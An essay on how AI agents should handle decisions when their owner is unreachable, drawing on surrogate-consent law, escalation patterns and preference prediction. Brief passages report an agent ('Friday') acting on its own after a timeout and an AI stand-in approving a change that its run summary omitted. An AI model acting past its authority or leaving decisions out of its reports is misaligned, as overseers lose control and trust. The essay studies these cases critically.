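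How much a delay helps depends on how likely the owner is to reply during it. The $22 plan works because the owner is expected to be up at 7. If the agent had no idea when the owner would be back, and the reply rate stayed at 0.1 per hour, there would be a 61% chance of still having no reply when the disk filled at 7. The expected loss would then be about $386, only $58 less than if the agent did nothing. If the owner were on a two-day trek without a phone signal, pausing the uploads would just add $30 to the cost.

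Small errors in the estimated reply time often do no harm. In the experiments with Friday, the number of situations in which it chose to ask stayed fairly flat over wide ranges of the average reply time, then dropped sharply at a certain point. A wrong estimate mattered mainly if it and the true value were on opposite sides of that drop. This will often happen with a person who is at their desk by day and asleep at night, so a separate estimate for nights would help more than a more precise overall average.

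### Making the wait cheaper

An agent can also lose less time while it waits by working on whatever doesn't depend on the open question, which in a long task is much of the work. While the owner sleeps, the agent moving the shop can test the payment page and prepare the storage order so that the owner only has to approve it. The agent does have to check that the work is really independent. Copying more product photos to the server, for example, fills the disk sooner and brings the deadline forward, even though it looks unrelated to the storage question.

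To work like this, the agent needs software that can hold one action without stopping everything else. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes such a system for managing work orders in chain stores. When an action needs approval, the system saves a snapshot of it, including the exact parameters, and gives the agent a reference number for the request. The agent can then carry on with other tasks or tell the user that the request is waiting. If someone approves the action, the system resumes it from the snapshot and notifies the agent. If they reject it, the agent gets the reason. Of the system's 85 tools, 20 require approval, so an agent that stopped completely for each request could spend much of its day waiting.

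Saved state also lets an agent wait for hours, days or indefinitely without using computing power, as in *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a sample program from Temporal, a company that makes software for long-running processes. The sample's time limit survives a crash. The program accepts an approval only if it carries the identifier of the pending request, so a late "yes" to an old question can't approve a new action. By default, the sample cancels the action if nobody replies within five minutes. Friday had the same time limit but went ahead on its own. Temporal's default would have kept Tambe from being volunteered for his talk, but it would let the disk fill up on the overnight server.

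In an example in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, an expense request triggers a reminder after 4 hours and goes to a manager after 24. The program checks before each step that the request is still waiting. Those intervals suit an expense claim, but the shop's disk would be full an hour before the first reminder. An agent with a deadline has to count back from it to set the intervals. Its reminder also has to be more likely to get through than the original message was. If the owner is asleep, for example, a phone call might wake them, but a second email won't.

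The longer a request waits, the more likely the situation is to have changed by the time somebody approves it. Pan and Hou's snapshot ensures that the system runs exactly the action the person approved, with the original parameters. That protects the person from an agent that quietly changes the request, but it doesn't guarantee that the action still makes sense. If the owner approves the storage at 7 a.m., the agent should check that it still costs $40 and that the extra space is still needed before placing the order.

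## Who decides instead of the principal

If the shop's owner hasn't answered by 3 a.m., the owner's business partner, spouse or freelance server technician might be awake. The agent needs one who is entitled to answer on the owner's behalf.

Hospitals regularly need someone to decide for a patient who can't. *Who Decides When a Patient Can't?* (DeMartino, Dudzinski and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that nearly 40% of adult medical inpatients, and over 90% of patients in some intensive care units, can't make their own medical decisions. Yet only 20 to 29% of Americans had an advance directive, a document that records someone's wishes about treatment or appoints a person to decide for them. For everyone else, most American states have a default surrogate statute, which specifies who may become the patient's surrogate, the person entitled to decide for them.

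### How a patient gets a surrogate

The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023) is a model law that states can adopt and amend. Delaware and Utah have versions of it, and Oklahoma enacted one in 2026, according to Medical Futility Blog's *Oklahoma Enacts Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2026).

Under the Act, everyone must presume that a patient can decide until a court or a health professional finds otherwise. One professional, normally a physician or psychologist, is enough, but they must examine the patient's current condition and sign a record of the cause, extent and probable duration of the incapacity. The patient's relatives and the surrogate can't make this finding, so they can't take over the patient's decisions by declaring the patient incapable. The finding may cover some decisions and not others, because a patient who can't compare two cancer treatments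 may still know who should choose between them. The finding also lapses when the cause of the incapacity goes away, for example when an infection clears up and the delirium ends.

The professional in charge must then make a reasonable effort to find out whether the patient has a surrogate. A health-care agent, whom the patient appointed in a power of attorney, or a guardian appointed by a court comes before anyone else. If there is no such person, or none is reasonably available, the Act gives this order:

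1. an adult whom the patient has named less formally, for example by telling a nurse
2. the patient's spouse or domestic partner, unless they are divorcing or have separated
3. adult children and parents
4. a partner who has lived with the patient for at least a year
5. adult siblings
6. adult grandchildren and grandparents
7. someone who has routinely helped the patient make decisions over the past six months
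8. a stepchild whom the patient helped to bring up and still has a relationship with
9. any other adult who has shown special care for the patient and knows their values.

A person is "reasonably available" if the hospital can contact them without undue effort and they are willing and able to act in time, given how urgent the decision is. The Act sets no number of minutes or calls. A daughter on a four-hour flight is available for a decision about next week's hip operation, but not for one about bleeding that surgeons must stop within the hour. The hospital can also move down the list if the person at the top answers the phone but won't carry out a surrogate's duty to follow the patient's wishes as far as anyone can find them out.

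This test is flexible, but it leaves doctors unsure what it requires. *Locating and Identifying Third-Party Decision-Makers* raises the question of whether several unsuccessful phone calls are enough, or whether the hospital must send a certified letter. An Illinois law that DeMartino and colleagues examined lets a hospital replace a surrogate who is "not available" after "reasonable inquiry", but does not define either phrase.

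People of equal rank may disagree. Suppose a widow has three adult children and no living parents. One child wants her to have the operation, one doesn't, and nobody has heard from the third. The Act requires the professional to make a reasonable effort to get the third child's view and then follow the majority. If the third can't be found, the tie remains and the state's other laws on incapacity apply, which may mean going to court. Only views that reach the professional count, so two children who agree don't have to wait for the third. The professional counts only the views of the highest class that has given any, so a patient's three siblings can't outvote her husband.

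The patient can interrupt this process by objecting to the finding of incapacity in speech, writing or any other clear act. The surrogate's power then stops, and the hospital must treat the patient as capable unless a court or a second, independent professional confirms the finding. The exception is when someone must decide quickly to prevent imminent death or serious harm. Only a court's confirmation is enough to withhold life-sustaining treatment that the patient is asking for. Patients can also reject a particular surrogate even when they lack capacity. For example, a woman who can't follow a discussion of her treatment may still make clear that she doesn't want her brother to decide for her.

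State laws vary a good deal around this pattern. DeMartino and colleagues found that 41 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and Washington, D.C.) provided for a default surrogate in March 2016. Thirty-five of these ranked the possible surrogates, seven of them only for decisions about life-sustaining treatment. Of the 22 jurisdictions with a rule for disputes between surrogates, 14 followed the majority and seven required consensus. By December 2024, only Massachusetts, Minnesota, Missouri and Rhode Island had no default surrogate law, according to Medical Futility Blog (2024). In March 2026, Wisconsin gave relatives the narrower power to arrange an incapacitated patient's move from hospital to follow-up care, the state's hospital association reports in *Governor Evers Signs Next-of-Kin Legislation* (WHA, 2026).

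### A fixed order or the person who knows the patient

A ranking can put the wrong person first. Under the Act, a brother who hasn't visited for fifteen years outranks the neighbour who drives the patient to dialysis three times a week.

West Virginia lets a clinician choose who decides for the patient. Its statute, *Selection of a surrogate*, ranks candidates from the spouse through adult children, parents, siblings and grandchildren to close friends. But the physician or advanced nurse practitioner may pass over people on the list to pick whoever is "best qualified", and must write the reasons in the patient's records. The criteria include regular contact with the patient, demonstrated care and concern, and the ability to visit and to meet the medical team in person. When several people have the same rank, the clinician picks one of them instead of counting votes.

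A relative who disagrees can go to court, but has to prove that the choice was invalid. If someone on the list objects to a decision to end life-prolonging treatment, the hospital carries out the decision after 72 hours unless a court stops it. This is a silence rule with a deadline, much like the diplomats' procedure, but an objection alone doesn't block the decision.

Colorado has gone further and dropped the ranking. Under the text in Justia's *2021 Colorado Code* (2021), the people interested in the patient's welfare try to agree on who should decide, and should choose someone close to the patient who is likely to know the patient's current wishes. This uses what the family knows, but it takes time, and a family that disagrees about the treatment may also disagree about the surrogate.

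A fixed order is faster and more certain, since a nurse who has never met the family can apply it. The Uniform Law Commission gives two other reasons to prefer it. A surrogate is supposed to be a check on the doctors, and doctors who choose the surrogate could choose one who agrees with them. Many Americans also have no doctor who knows them well, so the doctor's choice might be based on little more than convenience.

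The Commission also argues that a ranking suits most people. It relies on a 2008 review by Nina Kohn, who later helped draft the Act as its reporter, and Jeremy Blumenthal. The review found that Americans most often choose a spouse to decide for them, then a child, which supports the top of the list better than the rest. DeMartino and colleagues considered it unknown whether the different state rankings match what patients want, how far down these lists hospitals usually go, or whether patients fare better under one law than another.

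West Virginia and the Act disagree less than they seem to. Both start from a list of surrogates, and the Act lets a patient override its list with one sentence to a nurse. They differ on who can depart from the list when the patient has said nothing. For AI agents, the worry about doctors choosing agreeable surrogates seems to me decisive. An agent that can choose whom to ask can look for the person most likely to say yes. It might do this without bad intent, because it has learned that the partner approves things faster than the technician. The principal should therefore set the order in which the agent asks people, and the agent should have to record why it skipped anyone.

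### When nobody is on the list

Some patients have no family, friends or appointed agent. The Maryland Healthcare Ethics Committee Network's *Report of the Working Group on Alternatives to Guardianship* (2025) cites national estimates of 70,000 to 330,000 such "unrepresented" patients, a range so wide that no one can have counted them well.

In an emergency, Maryland hospitals can treat patients who cannot consent and have no surrogate. For anything else they must ask a court to appoint a guardian, and they file at least 200 such petitions a year over medical treatment. In the 2024 financial year one hospital waited 225 days for a guardian, and hospitals in Baltimore routinely waited 50 to 70 days just for a hearing. Many intensive care units consider replacing a breathing tube through the mouth with a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe, after 7 to 14 days, because a longer wait raises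 the risk of pneumonia and injury to the airway. Both that operation and switching off the ventilator need consent, so a patient without a surrogate may stay on the ventilator for months with the tube still in their mouth because nobody has the authority to approve either.

The working group considered paying state employees to travel between hospitals as public surrogates. It thought a single official might decide quickly but could impose his or her own values, and that the state was unlikely to fund the scheme. It proposed that each hospital have a committee of four hospital members and three outsiders. A decision would need the support of at least two from each group, so the hospital's staff couldn't decide alone. The committee could authorise, withhold or withdraw treatment, but couldn't discharge the patient, a decision in which the hospital has its own interest. The Maryland General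 Assembly's *Health Care Decisions Act* page records a hearing in the state's House of Delegates on a bill to create such committees.

Other states already have similar rules. Alabama, Arkansas, Arizona, North Dakota and Tennessee let an ethics committee or another designated body decide. Colorado, Florida, Montana and New York let physicians make routine decisions but require them to consult a committee or other clinicians on major ones. I think that division makes sense because it reserves the slow process for cases where a mistake would be serious.

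### Chains made in advance

People can avoid the default order by making a fallback chain, an ordered list of those who may decide if the people before them don't answer. Under the Uniform Law Commission's Act, someone who appoints a health-care agent can also appoint alternates. An alternate can act when the original agent dies, resigns, refuses or isn't reasonably available, and has the same authority as the original unless the document provides otherwise. If the original agent was only out of reach, the alternate's authority ends when the original is available again.

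The Commission recommends naming alternates but discourages naming co-agents, who hold the power at the same time, because they may disagree or some may be hard to reach. A default surrogate can have less power than someone the patient chose. For example, a default surrogate can't consent to sterilization at all in a state where even a guardian needs a court's permission to do so.

The British government has a plan for who decides whether to fire its nuclear missiles if the government is destroyed. A new prime minister names deputies who could make the decision if the prime minister were dead, and handwrites a "letter of last resort" for each of the four submarines that carry the missiles. A submarine's commander opens the letter only if an attack seems to have destroyed the government and nobody with authority is left to ask. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters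 unopened.

No government has published a letter of last resort. *The Human Button*, a 2008 BBC radio documentary, reported four options for the submarine's commander: retaliate, don't retaliate, join an ally's command if possible, or use their own judgment. An order to retaliate or not to retaliate makes the decision in advance. An instruction to join an ally passes the decision to another surrogate, who answers to a different country and may also be gone. An instruction to use their own judgment leaves the final decision to the commander, who, unlike the Maryland doctors, has the authority to make it but must do so without advice.

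Both chains also have a way to remove people who should no longer be on them. The letters are destroyed when their author leaves office, and under the Act a divorce petition cancels a spouse's appointment unless the document provides otherwise. A shop owner's contact list has no such safeguard, so it may still start with a technician who left in the spring.

### Escalation when an AI agent gets no answer

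Amazon Web Services (AWS) addresses unresponsive reviewers in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, its guidance for companies that run AI agents. If a reviewer doesn't respond before the timeout, AWS recommends that the system notify secondary reviewers, escalate to management, or fall back on a safe default, which typically means blocking the action. The guidance treats an approval process without a timeout or an escalation path as a mistake, because the agent can stall indefinitely.

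Whoever gets the question needs enough information to answer it. AWS recommends showing reviewers the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences, and recording who decided and when. A second reviewer needs this information more than the first. A partner who, unlike the shop's owner, doesn't know what is in the backups may be asked only "Approve deletion of /backup/old?" at 3 a.m. and approve it just to go back to sleep.

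The second reviewer also needs authority over the matter, and access to the approval button doesn't provide it. A manager can usually approve an expense because the company has given managers that power. A colleague on the night rota may be able to click "approve" without having any right to spend the money. At the shop, the technician may be the best judge of what to do about the disk and still have no say over the owner's $40. After an accident, the owner's spouse could consent to an operation on the owner under a surrogate statute, but the statute covers health care and gives nobody a right to run the shop. It also wouldn't apply tonight, because the owner is only asleep.

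The owner can settle who decides with a short instruction: "If I don't answer within an hour, ask my partner, then the technician. Either can approve up to $50 of storage. Nobody but me can approve deleting anything." This names the people, their order, the trigger and the limits. The software around the agent should start the one-hour timer, because the party that wants a decision shouldn't be the one to declare the principal unavailable. For the same reason, a surrogate can't certify the patient's incapacity.

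How long the agent waits for each person matters as much as who is on the list. Suppose the owner replies at a rate of 0.1 per hour at night, as before, the partner at 0.5, and the on-call technician at 2. If every question stays open until 5 a.m. and the three reply independently, the chance that nobody has answered by then is the product of each person's chance of not answering.

| Whom the agent asks, and when | Calculation | Chance of no answer by 5 a.m. |
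|---|---|---|
| Owner at 2:00 | e^(−0.3) | 74% |
| Owner at 2:00, partner at 4:45 | e^(−0.3 − 0.125) | 65% |
| Owner at 2:00, partner at 3:00, technician at 4:00 | e^(−0.3 − 1 − 2) | 4% |
| All three at 2:00 | e^(−0.3 − 1.5 − 6) | 0.04% |

An agent that waits for the owner until 4:45 gains almost nothing from being able to ask the partner. Asking everyone at once is the surest way to get an answer, but it wakes three people over $40 and may produce conflicting answers. Moving on to the next person each hour seems better here. The 4% estimate is too optimistic if the three tend to be unreachable at the same time, for example because the partner and the technician are at the same wedding. Once someone with authority answers, the agent should withdraw the question from the others, so that the technician doesn't say no after the agent has bought the storage.

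Even in a good escalation chain, everyone may be unreachable, so the owner has to decide beforehand what the agent should do then. Blocking the action by default is right for deleting backups, which can wait until morning, but not for buying storage that is needed sooner. The owner could instead allow a holding action, such as pausing the image uploads, or let the agent spend up to a fixed sum at its own discretion.

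### A software stand-in

Another program could also decide in the principal's place. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes a system, published in October 2026, in which AI agents write software from a set of specifications. A human sets the goal and keeps control of the most important parts of the design. When an agent needs a change it isn't allowed to make, it files a request with the exact wording of the change and the reason for it. In the ordinary mode, these requests wait for the human, and three runs ended with two, nine and six requests waiting.

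In the unsupervised mode, which the human has to switch on for each run, a separate reviewer model answers requests between rounds of work. It can accept or reject a request but can't reword it. If its confidence is below 0.6, it gives no answer, and the request stays open for the human. Otherwise the system writes the answer into the project's main design document, with a note that the model gave it, and the agent carries on. Each answer also goes on a list for the human to accept or reject. If the human rejects one, the project fails its automatic checks until someone undoes the work that depended on it.

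Grabowski argues for asking afterwards because asking first makes the human "the clock of the run". If the human would have approved, asking first delays the work for nothing, and if not, asking afterwards loses at most the work built on that one proposal. He advises people to settle questions before the run begins if the answers could invalidate a lot of work.

Grabowski tried both modes on a small number-guessing game. The supervised run took 15 minutes and stopped with one question for the human. The unsupervised run took 32 minutes. During it, the stand-in used a related power to approve, with a confidence of 0.70, a change to a promise that another part of the program relied on. The run's closing summary left that decision out. A later check found it waiting for the human's review, and Grabowski has since fixed the fault. The same model played every role, so the stand-in was likely to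 share the blind spots of the agent whose work it reviewed, which a human partner would be less likely to do.

The stand-in was tested on only one small game, so nobody can tell how often it answers as the human would have. Even if its confidence ratings were accurate, answers rated 0.6 would be wrong four times in ten. That may be tolerable in a software project, where the human can undo a bad decision later. On the overnight server, a stand-in with the same rules could reasonably approve the $40 of storage, which the owner can cancel in the morning. If it approved deleting the backups, the owner could still reject the decision at 7 a.m., but that wouldn't restore them.

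## Deciding as the principal would have decided

If the shop's owner doesn't answer and the agent reaches the business partner at 3 a.m., the partner could do what they would do with their own money, what they think the owner would do, or what they think is best for the shop. These may conflict.

American medical law has a usual order of standards for surrogate decisions. If the patient left instructions that cover the situation, the surrogate follows them. If not, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided, based on the patient's own values. If nobody knows enough about the patient to do that, the surrogate uses the best-interests standard and chooses whatever would be best for the patient.

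For example, suppose a man with advanced dementia gets pneumonia. If he once wrote "no antibiotics when I no longer recognise my children", and he no longer recognises them, his daughter should refuse antibiotics for him. If he wrote nothing but often talked about how his own father died, she has to work out what he would have said about antibiotics. If he is a stranger with no papers or relatives, whoever decides can only ask what would do him the most good.

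Instructions often don't cover the decision that has to be made. The owner's instructions for the server move, for example, didn't mention a full disk. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of the arguments about software that predicts patients' wishes, notes that even when a patient has an advance directive, it often doesn't fit the decision at hand.

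### Quinlan, Saikewicz and Cruzan

Substituted judgment began as a rule about money. In *Ex parte Whitbread* (1816), an English court allowed a gift from the estate of a person who had lost capacity, even though that person had no duty to support the recipient. The court tried to act on the motives the person would have had.

Its modern medical use comes mostly from two American cases. On the night of 15 April 1975, Karen Ann Quinlan stopped breathing for at least two fifteen-minute periods, and she never regained awareness. Her father asked to become her guardian, with the power to stop her respirator. Witnesses testified that, when talking about other people who were dying, she had firmly rejected such treatment for herself. The Supreme Court of New Jersey, in *In Re Quinlan* (1976), found these remarks too "remote and impersonal" to show what she would choose. It still allowed her guardian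 and family, after consulting her doctors and a hospital ethics committee, to give their "best judgment" of whether she would refuse the respirator. It added that society should accept their answer because most people would choose the same for themselves.

The result is a little odd, because the family's opinion presumably rested partly on the remarks the court had found too weak. The case also shows that a surrogate may judge a person's wishes correctly and still be wrong about the facts. The medical experts thought Quinlan would probably die soon after coming off the respirator, but she kept breathing without it and lived until 1985.

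A year later the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977), had to apply the idea to a man who had never been able to make such a decision. Joseph Saikewicz was 67 and had leukaemia. He had a profound intellectual disability, couldn't speak and had lived in state institutions since 1923. Chemotherapy offered a 30 to 40% chance of remission, which would probably last 2 to 13 months. Without treatment he would probably die within weeks or months, with little pain.

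Most people in that position choose chemotherapy. The court held that this didn't decide the matter, because most people know why they are suffering and can hope the treatment will help. To compare fairly, one would have to ask how many people would agree if told only that something painful would happen to them in a strange place, possibly under restraint, for reasons they couldn't understand. The court asked what Saikewicz would choose if he were competent, taking into account that he was not and never would be. Applying that test, it approved the decision not to treat him.

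Nobody can know what Saikewicz would have chosen if he had been competent, because he never had been. The court admitted that it had to rely more on objective facts about him than a court would with Quinlan, whose father had known her for years. In practice it came close to asking what was best for him, but from his point of view rather than an average patient's. Such facts can still help an agent that knows nothing about a shop owner's opinions. It may know that a backup could hold the owner's only copy of last year's orders, which is a better guide than what shop owners generally do with old backups.

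Neither case settled how strong the evidence of someone's wishes must be. Nancy Cruzan lost consciousness in a car crash in Missouri in 1983 and remained in a persistent vegetative state. Her parents wanted to stop her tube feeding. About a year before the crash, she had told a housemate that she wouldn't want to live as a "vegetable". Missouri required "clear and convincing" evidence, which is stricter than "more likely than not" but looser than "beyond reasonable doubt". The state's highest court found that her remarks didn't meet that standard.

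In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), five of the nine justices held that a state may require clear and convincing evidence of an incompetent patient's wishes before life-sustaining treatment is withdrawn. Their main reason was that nobody could correct a mistaken decision to stop treatment, whereas new evidence or a medical advance might still put right a mistaken decision to continue it. The majority also held that a state need not accept the judgment of close relatives, even loving ones, because they may have feelings of their own about watching a hopeless illness continue. It left open whether a state must defer to a surrogate the patient had chosen.

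Later in 1990, former colleagues of Cruzan described further conversations with her. A Missouri judge found the evidence clear and convincing, and Cruzan died that December after the feeding stopped.

Justice Brennan argued in dissent that a mistake in either direction is irrevocable for the patient, since nobody can give back years of unwanted treatment. His objection matters even more outside hospitals. Requiring strong evidence before an irreversible step makes sense when waiting keeps the other options open, as with the owner's backups, but much less sense when waiting itself causes a loss, as with the storage.

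### Best interests that include the person's wishes

Section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets a different test for England and Wales. Anyone who decides for a person without capacity must decide in that person's best interests. To do so, they must consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially any written statement, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced the decision. They must also consult carers and anyone the person has named, where practicable and appropriate.

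The best interests test in English law uses much the same evidence as substituted judgment, but in a different way. The government's explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* state that best interests "is not a test of 'substituted judgement'", and that no factor has priority over the others. They then say that well-thought-out written statements are likely to carry particular weight, which is hard to reconcile with giving no factor priority. Suppose a woman who hated hospitals breaks her hip and can no longer decide for herself. If her family is sure that she would have refused an operation, an American surrogate should refuse it. An English doctor has to weigh her dislike of hospitals against her chance of walking again, and could operate.

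People in England and Wales can refuse medical treatment in advance, and the refusal is binding. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court held in *Aintree v James* that the purpose of the best-interests test is to consider matters from the patient's point of view.

Two further parts of section 4 are useful for an agent whose principal is asleep. The decision-maker must consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity and when, so that decisions that can wait are left to the person. A holding action likewise leaves the decision to the principal. Someone who has followed all the required steps complies with the section if they reasonably believed at the time that the decision was in the person's best interests, even if it turns out badly.

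### The same order for money and property

The American order also applies to people who manage someone else's finances. A power of attorney is a document in which a principal authorises an agent to act for them, often in case they lose capacity later. Section 114 of West Virginia's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* requires the agent to follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as the agent actually knows them, and otherwise to act in the principal's best interest. The agent must also stay within the authority the document grants. The principal can't waive either duty.

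Whitton (2013), in *Understanding Duties and Conflicts of Interest*, explains that substituted judgment is preferred in the official comment on this section because it better protects a person's self-determination. Whitton was the reporter for the model act on which West Virginia's law is based. The principal doesn't have to write the expectations down, and doing so may even be harmful because written expectations stay the same when circumstances change.

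Whitton gives the example of Douglas, who appoints his wife as his agent and his eldest son as her successor. Douglas and his wife have always decided together how much to give each child. They have paid one child's deposit on a house, another's law school fees and a third's legal bills after a drink-driving charge. The wife knows what Douglas expects, so she can decide as he would have. No one has told the son what his siblings received. If he takes over, he may have to fall back on his father's best interest, even though his father had definite views. Each successor may therefore know less about the principal's wishes than the one before, so a principal who names a second or third person to ask should tell them more than the first.

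"Actually known" also limits what counts as an expectation. If the owner has told the agent "never let the shop go down over a small bill", the agent knows something relevant to the storage, but if it has only observed that most shop owners would pay, it has a guess about owners in general. Under section 114, even certain knowledge of the owner's wishes wouldn't enlarge the agent's authority. The model act requires the document to grant some powers expressly, including the power to make gifts, so an agent without that power can't make a gift even if the principal would obviously have wanted it.

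### How often surrogates are right

Substituted judgment depends on how well the surrogate knows the patient. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 English-language studies that used the same basic method. In each study, researchers described a situation in which the patient would be unable to decide, asked the patient whether they would want a certain treatment, and separately asked the surrogate to predict the patient's answer. One study asked patients to imagine being in a coma for months after a stroke, with little hope of waking, and to say whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stopped.

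Together the studies put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and compared 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's answer about 68% of the time. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007), a later article on the review, adds that the two most popular remedies didn't help. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those the law would have appointed, and surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were no more accurate than those who hadn't. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate than surrogates.

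These figures come from calm people answering hypothetical questions. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that real surrogates do worse, because they are under stress and may not understand the medical facts. Also, no one can check the predictions against what patients want once they are incapacitated.

Later research suggests that discussing end-of-life preferences may make surrogates more confident without making them much more accurate. *I Wish I Knew*, which examines how well older adults know their partners' preferences, cites evidence that people who have discussed the subject are less likely to answer "I don't know", but not clearly more likely to be right. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates draw on earlier conversations and that these make them confident of deciding correctly. An AI agent with a long record of its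 principal's messages could have the same problem, so its assessors should measure its accuracy and not rely on its confidence.

Surrogates also project their own wishes onto the patient. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships what treatment they would choose for themselves, what they would choose for their partner and what their partner would choose. Participants tended to predict that their partner would choose much as they would themselves. The mixed-methods study likewise found that surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set aside their own.

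Projection can be fairly accurate when most people agree, which makes a figure like 68% hard to interpret. Suppose 300 of 400 patients would refuse to be kept alive in a permanent coma and the other 100 would want to be. The table compares three ways of predicting their wishes.

| Method of prediction | Correct for the 300 who would refuse | Correct for the 100 who would want treatment | Total correct |
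|---|---|---|---|
| Predict refusal for everyone | 300 | 0 | 75% |
| Know the patient well enough to be right three times in four | 225 | 75 | 75% |
| Assume the patient agrees with the surrogate, when the two are no more alike than strangers | 225 | 25 | 62.5% |

A surrogate who knows nothing about the patient and assumes the patient shares their own preferences would be right 62.5% of the time. The 68% accuracy in the real studies could therefore reflect rather little knowledge of the individual. The calculation doesn't estimate how much surrogates know, because those studies covered many scenarios with different majorities.

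The first two methods make the same number of errors, but about different people. Predicting what most patients want gives the wrong answer for every patient who wants something else. Likewise, an agent that deletes old backups because few owners ever need them will be wrong about every owner who does.

### Predicting a patient's wishes by computer

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule much like the first one in the table. Their rule, which they derived from surveys of the American public, predicts that every patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise doesn't want it. They applied it to the scenarios from the earlier studies that involved life-saving treatment and had enough data. In those scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time.

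Both scores are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier, involving familiar situations such as comas. When a scenario gave no numbers, the researchers counted a gloomy description as a prediction of refusal and a hopeful one as a prediction of acceptance, which could have inflated the rule's score. The result is still striking, because a rule with no information about the individual did as well as people who had often known the patient for decades.

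The researchers expected a better version to be more accurate than surrogates by using facts about the patient. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts that Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014. Large surveys would record people's age, sex, education, religion and other characteristics, along with their attitudes and the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would probably choose.

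*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a version based on the patient's own words. It would be a large language model further trained on the patient's digital footprint, such as their social media posts. Wendler, who co-wrote the 2006 review and the 2014 proposal, is also a co-author of this paper.

A personalised predictor would prove little by scoring above 68%, since a crude rule scored 78.5% on easier questions. A test should compare the predictor with surrogates and with the majority answer on the same scenarios. It should also report the predictor's accuracy separately for patients who disagree with the majority, because personal data could make the most difference for them.

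### Whether a good prediction is enough

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that this is the right decision. Surrogates may get the factual question wrong by projecting their own preferences onto the patient. A predictor avoids this to the extent that its training data come from patients rather than relatives. It could also relieve relatives of some of the strain of guessing. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that relatives often feel solely responsible for a life-or-death guess when no treatment is medically best and the choice depends on the patient's values.

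The main objection to predictors concerns the moral claim. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* explains the worry that decisions should follow from the patient's own values, while a population-level predictor relies on facts such as race, age or income. If 90% of educated men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in advanced dementia, a particular man in that group probably would too, but the statistic wouldn't be his reason for refusing. The Massachusetts court similarly wrote that individual choice isn't determined "by the vote of the majority".

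One reply is that the prediction can count as evidence of what the patient would choose without being treated as his reason. The same court called evidence of what most people would do "an important consideration" in working out what an individual would want, provided their situations are really alike. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that a surrogate could use the prediction as evidence and still make the decision. Another reply is to personalise the predictor, since a man's own writing is better evidence of his values than his age is. This helps only partly, because a model trained on his posts might predict his choice correctly from his taste in music, which wouldn't be his reason either. But the law accepts the judgment of relatives who say "he'd hate that", even when they can't give his reasons.

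The objection is therefore strongest when a predictor decides alone. If it predicts that a father would refuse antibiotics, a daughter who knows he changed his mind after his brother recovered can reject the prediction. Without someone who knows the patient and can overrule the predictor, nothing stops it from treating an unusual patient as a typical one.

Some patients also care more about who decides than about the choice itself. A woman may want her husband to decide because she trusts him, or because he will have to live with the result. If he then chooses something she wouldn't have chosen, a study of surrogate accuracy counts it as an error, even though he did what she asked. Shalowitz and colleagues accept that accuracy can't settle whether patients or families would be better off with a predictor. They suggest that people state in an advance directive whether they would rather rely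 on a surrogate or on the prediction.

The shop's owner can make the same choice by writing, "If you can't reach me, do what my partner says, even if you think I'd disagree." An agent that then overruled the partner because it could predict the owner's wishes more accurately would disobey the owner.

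## How a machine infers wishes without new input

An owner who writes "do what my partner says" has told the agent who decides. If the owner left no such instruction and nobody answers, an agent that infers the owner's wishes has to rely on what it already knows about the owner.

An agent can hold a probability distribution over what its owner wants, which is a list of possible wishes with a probability for each, based on the owner's instructions, past choices and corrections. The agent moving the shop might estimate a 95% chance that the owner will never need the old backups, because the owner has never opened one, and a 5% chance that one of them holds the only copy of last year's orders. It then works out what each action would cost on average. Deleting the backups costs $1,000 (a 5% chance of losing $20,000), letting the shop go down costs $600, and buying storage costs $40, so the agent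 prefers to buy storage. (Pausing the uploads only postpones the choice.) Under the best-guess rule, the agent would consider only the most likely wish and delete the backups.

Under Bayes' rule, only new evidence changes an agent's probability distribution over what its principal wants. An agent that thinks for another hour may notice an arithmetic mistake or an email it had overlooked. But if its confidence rises from 70% to 90% on the same facts, at least one of those estimates was wrong.

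### The assistance game

The standard mathematical model of this kind of agent is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined for a human H and a robot R. Both players are scored by what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. The game consists of:

- a set of world states *S*
- a set of actions for each player, *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ
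- a rule *T*(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) that gives the probability of each next state
- a set Θ of possible preferences, of which one, θ, is the human's
- a reward *R*(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which both players receive
- a starting distribution *P*₀(s, θ), which both players know
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

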